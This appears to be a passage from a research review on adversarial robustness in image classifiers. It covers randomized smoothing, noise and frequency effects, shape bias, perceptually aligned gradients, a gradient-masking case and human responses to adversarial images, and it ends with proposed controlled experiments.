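The proof for two classes shows that, as an attacker moves the image, an original classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the attack loses its majority fastest. A change of length 1 lowers this classifier's probability for the correct label from 99% to Φ(2.33 − 1/0.5), or 63%, and a change of 1.16 lowers it to 50%. Every other classifier that starts at 99% keeps its majority at least up to that length. Since the classifier with the flat boundary loses its majority at exactly that length, nobody can prove a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

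Nobody can compute the probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates them by running the network on many noisy copies of the input. For example, if about 690 copies all get the same label, p_A is at least 0.99 with 99.9% confidence.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues guaranteed the correct answer for 49% of images under any change with an ℓ2 length below 0.5, using a model with 67% clean accuracy. Extending the radius to 3 required noise with σ = 1, and lowered the guaranteed share to 12% and clean accuracy to 44%. The common ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 allows changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 6.1 on a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, about twice the larger radius.

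Later methods make robustness depend even less on what the classifier has learned. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification, and it lets the noise level vary between images instead of using the usual single level. An ordinary classifier can follow such a denoiser, so the combined system can have a guaranteed margin without any change in the classifier's features. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) extends the guarantees from labels to a network's internal representations.

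### What noise does to the boundary

Smoothing leaves a linear classifier unchanged, because noise is as likely to push an image toward a flat boundary as away from it. But it does remove small irregularities. If 1% of the noisy copies of an image land in a small region of wrong answers, that region changes the vote by only one percentage point. The claim that boundaries are simpler near the data is therefore largely true by construction for smoothed classifiers, although each answer takes hundreds of runs of the underlying network, which may still have all of these regions.

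Training on noise without taking a vote gives no such assurance. Georgiev and colleagues found at least as many thin spikes in noise-trained networks as in standard ones. Training on noise also doesn't guarantee high accuracy on new noisy images. With noise of σ = 0.15 on CIFAR-10, a network trained by Ford and colleagues correctly classified 99.9% of noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

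A classifier with a simple boundary can withstand random noise even when every classifier that withstands attacks must be complex. Nakkiran proves this for a fuller version of his hard problem, in which a faint shortcut reveals the label. Each input contains many pairs of numbers. The second number in each pair equals the first if the label is 0 and exceeds it by 2ε if the label is 1. Random noise of up to ε per number never creates a gap of 2ε in an input with label 0, and it leaves a gap of at least 2ε in about half of the pairs in an input with label 1. With 20 pairs, a program that checks for at least one such gap misclassifies about one in a million inputs with label 1. But an attacker can close every gap by moving both numbers in each pair by ε, which makes the shortcut useless.

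### Does noise favour genuine features?

The usual argument for genuine features fails if random noise replaces the attack. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, an attacker can reverse 10,000 weak features together, but random changes to them mostly cancel. The following accuracies come from adding Gaussian noise to every feature in that model:

| Change to the inputs | Average of the weak features | Strong feature |
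|---|---|---|
| None | 99.87% | 95% |
| Attack of 0.06 per feature | 0.13% | 95% |
| Noise, σ = 0.06 | 99.86% | 95% |
| Noise, σ = 1 | 98.3% | 80.7% |
| Noise, σ = 2 | 91.0% | 67.2% |

The average of the weak features remains a better predictor than the strong feature at every noise level, so training on noise doesn't push a model to rely on the strong feature instead. Photographs are a less extreme case, because a faint cue that appears in only a few places can't be averaged this way.

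Training on random noise also affects what networks respond to. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, studied a smoothed ImageNet ResNet-50 trained on Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 but never on attacks. They altered photographs by up to an ℓ2 length of 40, taking 300 gradient steps to raise the score of a chosen class and averaging the gradient at each step over 20 noisy copies. The altered photographs resembled the chosen class, as they do for adversarially trained networks, whereas those from a standard network looked more like noise. Adding adversarial training to the smoothed network made no large visible difference.

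The pictures also depended on the noise level. With σ = 0.25, the procedure scattered features of the class across the image, while with σ = 1 it tended to draw a single object. Many images still lacked overall coherence. For example, a picture of a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes.

Adversarial training is therefore unnecessary for gradients that trace recognisable objects, probably because noise, like an ℓ2 attack, penalises sensitivity in every direction. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) also derives a link between the loss on Gaussian noise and the alignment of a model's gradients with the data. But Kaur and colleagues' experiment doesn't separate the effect of training on noise from that of averaging over it. Cohen and colleagues cite earlier work in which averaging alone, over noisy copies of the input, made an ordinary classifier's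 gradients much easier to interpret. Kaur and colleagues also judged their pictures by eye.

Feather and colleagues seemed to find the opposite. They trained networks on random changes of the same size as their attacks, and this did not make metamers more recognisable. The difference in noise level could explain this. On ImageNet, noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 194, far more than the usual attack budgets, but it typically changes a linear score only as much as an attack of length 0.5 does. Random changes as small as an attack therefore hardly affect the score.

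In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) describe reduced reliance on texture as a known side effect of both adversarial and noise training. However, they warn that images with conflicting cues show which cue a network prefers, and that the network may still depend on the other. This suggests caution about how much noise training changes a network's features.

Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, fine-tuned a vision transformer on 10,000 ImageNet photographs with either Gaussian noise or blur. They call this adversarial training, although they did not choose the noise or blur to fool the model. Fine-tuning on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3%, but fine-tuning on one corruption did not help with the other. They used sparse autoencoders to compare the features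 active on clean and corrupted versions of each image. For blur, the similarity was almost the same before and after fine-tuning. The model had become more accurate without an obvious change in its features, though heavier training might have changed them more.

### Fine detail and broad patterns

An image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, where low frequencies describe broad areas of light and colour and high frequencies describe fine detail. Photographs have most of their contrast in the low frequencies, while Gaussian noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so it obscures fine detail first. A network trained on noisy images should then learn to rely more on broad patterns.

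*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) tested this by adding one wave at a time to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and recording the errors. The standard network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training and adversarial training both made networks much more robust at high frequencies but slightly less robust at the lowest ones. With random noise limited to the lowest frequencies, the standard network made less than half as many errors as the other two.

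The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-10-C, a set of test images with 15 common corruptions:

| Test images | Standard | Noise-trained | Adversarially trained | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
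| Average of all 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 86.1% |

Fog and contrast changes mainly affect low frequencies. AutoAugment, which trains a network on varied image transformations, avoided most of the trade-off.

Frequency doesn't fully explain these effects. Yin and colleagues also trained a network on random noise with the same average strength as fog at each frequency. This made the network more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on the densest real fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail more easily than broad patterns, because so much of the information in photographs is in the broad patterns.

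Later work supports the general picture but adds exceptions. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on the dataset and architecture as well as the training. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) swapped frequencies between clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images. Most of the damage came from the attacks' middle and high frequencies in standard models, and from their low and middle frequencies in adversarially trained models. Adversarial training thus leaves models vulnerable to changes in the broad patterns they come to rely on.

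### How an average hides opposite effects

Adversarial training raised average accuracy on the 15 corruptions by almost four percentage points, but greatly reduced accuracy on fog. The average rose because the set contains three kinds of noise and five kinds of blur, most of which mainly affect fine detail. Average accuracy on fog and contrast fell from 86.1% to 74.8%.

Another common score, the mean corruption error, gives the opposite verdict on the same results. It divides a network's error rate on each corruption by the standard network's and then averages these ratios, so that 100% means no change and lower is better. The adversarially trained network scored 108%. Two of the corruptions show how this happens:

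| Corruption | Error rate, standard | Error rate, adversarially trained | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 32.3% | 17.3% | 0.53 |
| Brightness | 5.1% | 13.0% | 2.55 |
| Average | 18.7% | 15.1% | 1.54 |

Average accuracy improves by 3.6 points, but the average ratio gets 54% worse because it gives more weight to new errors on images that used to be easy.

Averages over severity can also hide large losses. In a separate test by Ford and colleagues, a noise-trained network classified 19.4% of images correctly under the most severe change of contrast, compared with 85.7% for a standard network. The measured loss also depends on how the images are stored. On ImageNet, noise training lowered accuracy in the densest fog from 51.0% to 39.6% when the researchers applied the fog directly. On the benchmark's published files, which had also gone through JPEG compression, accuracy fell from 42.9%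 to 40.3%.

Some papers still report a single average across corruption types. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) reports an average gain of 0.57% over other adversarially trained models across all the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. Such a gain could come from small improvements on every corruption or from a large improvement on noise and a loss on fog. The same uncertainty applies to the ImageNet-C comparison by Moayeri and colleagues, in which standard and robust networks kept about the same share of their accuracy.

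### Broad patterns can be spurious too

A network that relies less on fine detail and more on broad, low-frequency patterns may also rely more on backgrounds, such as the meadow behind a cow. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) shows that networks learned low-frequency shortcuts even in tasks where texture distinguishes the classes. Light fog lowered their accuracy by as much as 70%, and removing low frequencies from the images improved accuracy in fog by up to 40%.

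The linear model of Moayeri and colleagues gives a similar result. If each feature receives independent noise with standard deviation σ, the average squared error grows by σ² times the sum of the squared weights. This penalty favours spreading weight over several features, as an ℓ2 attack does. Suppose again that a core and a spurious feature always have the same value in training and that the unavoidable error is 0.01. With σ = 0.1, a model that uses only the core feature has an average error of 0.02. A model that divides its weight equally between the two features has an average error of 0.015, because their noise partly cancels. Training on noise would therefore favour the model that also uses the spurious feature.

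It is uncertain whether this happens in photographs. Tests of noise-trained networks have mostly used noise, blur and weather effects, which leave objects against their usual backgrounds, such as a cow in a meadow. Swapping the backgrounds, as Moayeri and colleagues did for adversarially trained networks, would test this directly.

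## Does learning genuine features make a model robust, and how can cause be told from correlation?

Genuine features alone cannot guarantee robustness. Suppose the 10,000 weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' model are the fine texture of a cow's coat. A classifier that averages them relies only on the cow, yet an attack lowers its accuracy from 99.87% to 0.13%. Learning genuine features might still make real networks more robust, since many genuine features are large. Researchers have explored this without training on attacks, by training networks to use shape, to have gradients that trace objects, or to model whole images.

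### Training for shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made texture useless as a cue by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This mostly kept the object's outline but replaced its texture. When shape and texture conflicted, a ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images classified by shape rather than texture 81% of the time, compared with 22% for a standard ResNet-50 and 96% for people.

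The shape-trained network was more accurate than the standard one under almost every distortion tested, including noise and changes of contrast, but not under blur. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested deliberate attacks instead, on 48 ResNet-50s, including some trained on repainted photographs. Changing each colour value by at most half a level cut a standard network's accuracy from 76.15% to 18.39%. Among networks without adversarial training, those with a stronger preference for shape were not significantly more resistant. The most resistant networks had all had adversarial training, and they followed shape only about half the time.

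This may be because a network can recognise shapes by their sharp edges. When Gavrikov and Keuper filtered fine detail out of the test photographs, shape-trained networks kept 56% of their accuracy on average, while the standard network kept 63%. The shape-trained networks therefore still needed fine detail, which is easy to attack.

*Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training* (2020) reports that networks trained to use both shape and texture better resist a single-step attack. This is weak evidence, since even a standard network can partly withstand such an attack and still fail almost completely under PGD. Repainting the training images also makes them more varied, which could itself improve robustness. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) raises this objection and treats the idea that shape preference causes robustness as only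 a hypothesis.

### Training for gradients that trace objects

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, found a much clearer effect. They trained networks on unaltered images and added a term to the ordinary loss:

λ · sum over classes y of [1 − cos(∇f_y(x), g(x, y))]

Here ∇f_y(x) is the gradient of the score for class y, and g(x, y) is a direction in which image x should change to look more like that class. The cosine is 1 when the two directions are the same, so the term penalises gradients that point in other directions. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

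The best target directions came from a diffusion model. Ganz and colleagues took the change that the model would make to a noisy image when told the class, and subtracted the change it would make without that information. Simpler targets pointed from the image towards one arbitrary training picture of the class, or towards the average of all its pictures. The results for ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, under AutoAttack, were:

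| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradients towards one picture per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Gradients towards the class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
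| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

Increasing λ made the gradients look more like objects and made the networks more robust. Because Ganz and colleagues changed the gradients deliberately, this is evidence of cause, not just correlation.

But the results with simple targets suggest that genuine features are not the cause. A direction towards one arbitrary photograph of a frog also points towards the pond in it, yet training with such targets still gave 46.63% robust accuracy. Photographs have most of their contrast in broad areas of light and colour, so the network probably learned from these targets to respond to broad patterns, whether in the animal or the background. This fits the explanation by Srinivas and colleagues that robust networks have natural-looking gradients because they are insensitive to changes that no photograph would contain. That insensitivity could produce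 both the gradients and the robustness.

### Meaningful attacks on a fragile model

Object-like gradients do not guarantee robustness either. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed that a model will be robust if attacks on it usually look meaningful to people. Theirs is the classifier in which an attack turned a cloud into a mountain. It takes each CIFAR image at four resolutions, from 32 pixels a side down to 4, with random noise and small shifts. Separate classifiers make predictions from several of the network's layers, and a rule called CrossMax combines their scores so that no single layer can determine the result.

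Fort and Lakshminarayanan measured a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 for networks without adversarial training. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) then found severe gradient masking, because the random changes made the loss jagged and CrossMax hid useful gradients. They replaced CrossMax with a simple average, averaged the gradients over many random draws, and tested the original defence on the resulting images. On networks trained with the published code, this attack lowered accuracy to about 11% on CIFAR-10 and about 14% on CIFAR-100, compared with 61.8% and 47.9% under AutoAttack.

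The first version of their attack had put the accuracy near zero because of a programming error. Fort (2025) describes the error in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round could change the image by a further 8/255. The figures of 11% and 14% come from the corrected attack. Fort reports a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the classifier. The method therefore gives some robustness, but far less than one would expect from its gradients.

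### Classifiers that model the whole image

An ordinary classifier learns only which label goes with an image, so it can rely on the meadow alone if a meadow usually predicts "cow". A generative classifier learns what images of each class look like, which requires modelling the cow as well. It then chooses the label under which the image is most probable.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, built generative classifiers from diffusion models. To classify an image, they added noise to it, had the model predict the noise once for each possible label, and chose the label with the smallest error. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 79.4%, compared with 32.2% for standard training. Accuracy on tissue slides from a hospital that was not in the training data was 90.8%, compared with 78.3%. The diffusion model had 395 million parameters and the smallest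 ordinary network had 26 million, but larger ordinary networks did no better than the smallest on Waterbirds. On a text dataset, with models of the same size, the generative classifier had higher worst-group accuracy (61.4% against 35.7%) but lower average accuracy.

Li and colleagues did not attack these classifiers. They cite four earlier papers in which generative classifiers improved adversarial robustness, but the two benefits could have different causes. Diffusion classifiers also use random noise and many passes through the network, so attacks on them can easily fail for the same reasons as attacks on the multi-resolution method.

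Their analysis of artificial data suggests why a classifier could avoid spurious features yet remain vulnerable to attack. A linear generative classifier gave almost no weight to a spurious feature when the core feature averaged ±1 with a standard deviation of 0.15. When the standard deviation rose to 0.6, it did worse than an ordinary linear classifier, even on examples where the spurious feature was misleading. The generative classifier gives more weight to features that vary little within a class relative to the difference between classes. A core feature that averages ±0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.003 is as consistent, relative to its size, as one that averages ±1 with 0.15, but an attacker who can change it by 0.03 can reverse its sign.

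Retraining only the last layer of an ordinary network is a test that takes less compute. This retraining is known to reduce reliance on backgrounds. If using genuine features were enough for robustness, the retrained network should also withstand attacks better than the original.

### Are people affected by adversarial images?

People have the concepts that classifiers are supposed to learn, and small adversarial changes to an image rarely affect what they see. In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues found that images made to fool ordinary networks could also fool people. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, this happens only when people have limited time to look.

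In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found a smaller effect without a time limit. In three experiments with almost 400 people each, participants saw two altered versions of one photograph and chose, for example, the one that looked more like a cat. The researchers had altered one version to make networks more likely to answer "cat". With changes of 2 to 16 levels per colour value, people chose that version about 54% to 56% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance.

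In one of these experiments, the two versions pushed networks towards different classes. With changes of only two levels, people's choices agreed with the attack 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a neural network that was not used to make the images. When people only had to name what was in a picture, they made few mistakes even with changes of 16 levels.

Earlier evidence was less clear. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often predict how a machine will label adversarial images, including patterns that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of this agreement to educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour, which were easier because the list of possible answers was short. With controls for these factors, agreement fell almost to chance. Veerabadran and colleagues' experiment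 with two target classes is less open to this objection, because people's choices between the same two pictures depended on which class the question named.

The small effect suggests that some of the patterns used in attacks are weak evidence for people too. Having a concept may therefore mean giving non-robust features little weight rather than ignoring them. These features affect people's choices mainly when the visible object does not make the answer clear.

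People in these experiments see only attacks designed for networks, because nobody can compute gradients through a person's visual system, so the results do not measure people's worst-case performance. The comparison of 52% with 85.3% is fairer than most, since the tested network also saw images made for other networks. But concepts are not the only difference between people and networks. Veerabadran and colleagues note that people learn from richer surroundings, use vision for many tasks and have feedback connections in the visual cortex, any of which could contribute to their resistance.

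The same limit applies to Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate that people would reach 90.46% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images. Three members of the team classified the 2,629 images on which their best network had failed. Their average accuracy was 25 percentage points lower on the attacked versions than on the originals. The estimate assumes that people would correctly classify all 7,371 images that the network got right.

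The team judged that 727 of the attacked images no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of these, most of the human viewers gave the same wrong answer as the network. Excluding the 727 images raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%. So some of the network's failures under attack are reasonable responses to a changed picture, but most are not.

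### What else differs between robust and standard models?

Robust networks usually have lower clean accuracy, which could itself explain why they use different features. Gavrikov and Keuper's measurements of the ResNet-50s published by Salman and colleagues suggest a better comparison:

| ℓ2 budget in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack of 0.5/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.81% | 18.88% |
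| 0.05 | 75.58% | 46.86% |
| 1 | 70.42% | 64.37% |
| 5 | 56.14% | 53.63% |

The networks with budgets of 0 and 0.05 have almost the same clean accuracy but very different resistance to this weak attack. If they also differed in their reliance on backgrounds, lower clean accuracy could not explain the difference. The ℓ2 networks that Moayeri and colleagues tested had budgets of at least 0.25. To make a similar comparison at a budget of 5, a researcher would need a standard network with about 56% accuracy. Training on fewer images or stopping early would produce one, but either could also change its features, so it would be safer to try both.

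The choice of norm and budget also matters. The network trained with a budget of 1 appears more robust here than the one trained with a budget of 5, but a stronger attack would probably reverse their order. A study that tests only one budget could therefore rank the networks wrongly and misjudge how their features change with robustness.

Robust and standard networks often differ in data and capacity too. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 300 million synthetic images, with softened labels and averaged weights. Comparing it with a smaller standard network trained on 50,000 photographs would mix the effects of robustness with those of size, data and training method. Gavrikov and Keuper found that many correlations reported in earlier studies disappeared when they compared only networks of the same design.

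Gradient masking can invalidate a comparison by making a model appear more robust than it is. The multi-resolution classifier appeared to have 62% robust accuracy but actually had 11%, so any conclusions about robust features drawn from it would have been unreliable.

### An experiment for each claim

A controlled experiment would train copies of one network from the same starting weights, on the same images in the same order, and vary only the attack, as Elimadi did with GPT-2. It would repeat this with several sets of starting weights and include networks trained on random noise. Gradient-free attacks would help check for gradient masking. Standard networks with reduced accuracy would show how much of any difference comes from lower clean accuracy.

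To test the claim that robust models learn more genuine features than standard ones, researchers could freeze networks of both kinds, train a new last layer for each on objects pasted onto random backgrounds, and test them on objects and backgrounds from a new source. Since the background would no longer predict the class, accuracy would depend on how well the frozen layers represent the object. Some classes should differ in outline and others only in fine markings. Higher accuracy from the robust networks on both kinds of class would confirm the claim, and equal or lower accuracy on both would refute it. A gain on outlines alone would mean that adversarial training favours large features, whether or not they are genuine.

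**Robust models rely less on spurious features.** To test this claim, the researchers would paste animals onto plain backgrounds whose colour matches the class in 95% of the training images. They would do separate runs with the two background colours 8, 16 and 64 levels apart in each colour value. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can move each colour eight levels towards the other, which reverses the smallest difference, erases the middle one and removes only a quarter of the largest. After training, the researchers would swap the backgrounds and count how many answers change. The results would confirm the claim if robust networks changed fewer answers than standard networks at all three differences, under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training. They would refute it as a general rule if robust networks changed as many answers or more at 64 levels, even if they relied less on the smaller colour differences.

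To test whether robust models have simpler boundaries, researchers could draw straight lines between test images of different classes and count how often the predicted label changes along each line. A line from a dog to a truck needs only one change, but if the labels run dog, cat, dog, truck, there are three. Multiplying all the network's scores by ten changes the curvature of the loss but not this count. If robust networks had fewer changes both near the images and halfway between them, that would confirm the claim, in the sense that their boundaries have fewer bends and islands. As many changes or more along the whole line would refute it, and a drop only near the images would support only the claim that boundaries are simpler there. The test should also include artificial data with wrong labels and data whose classes only a winding boundary can separate robustly, because theory predicts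 opposite results for the two.
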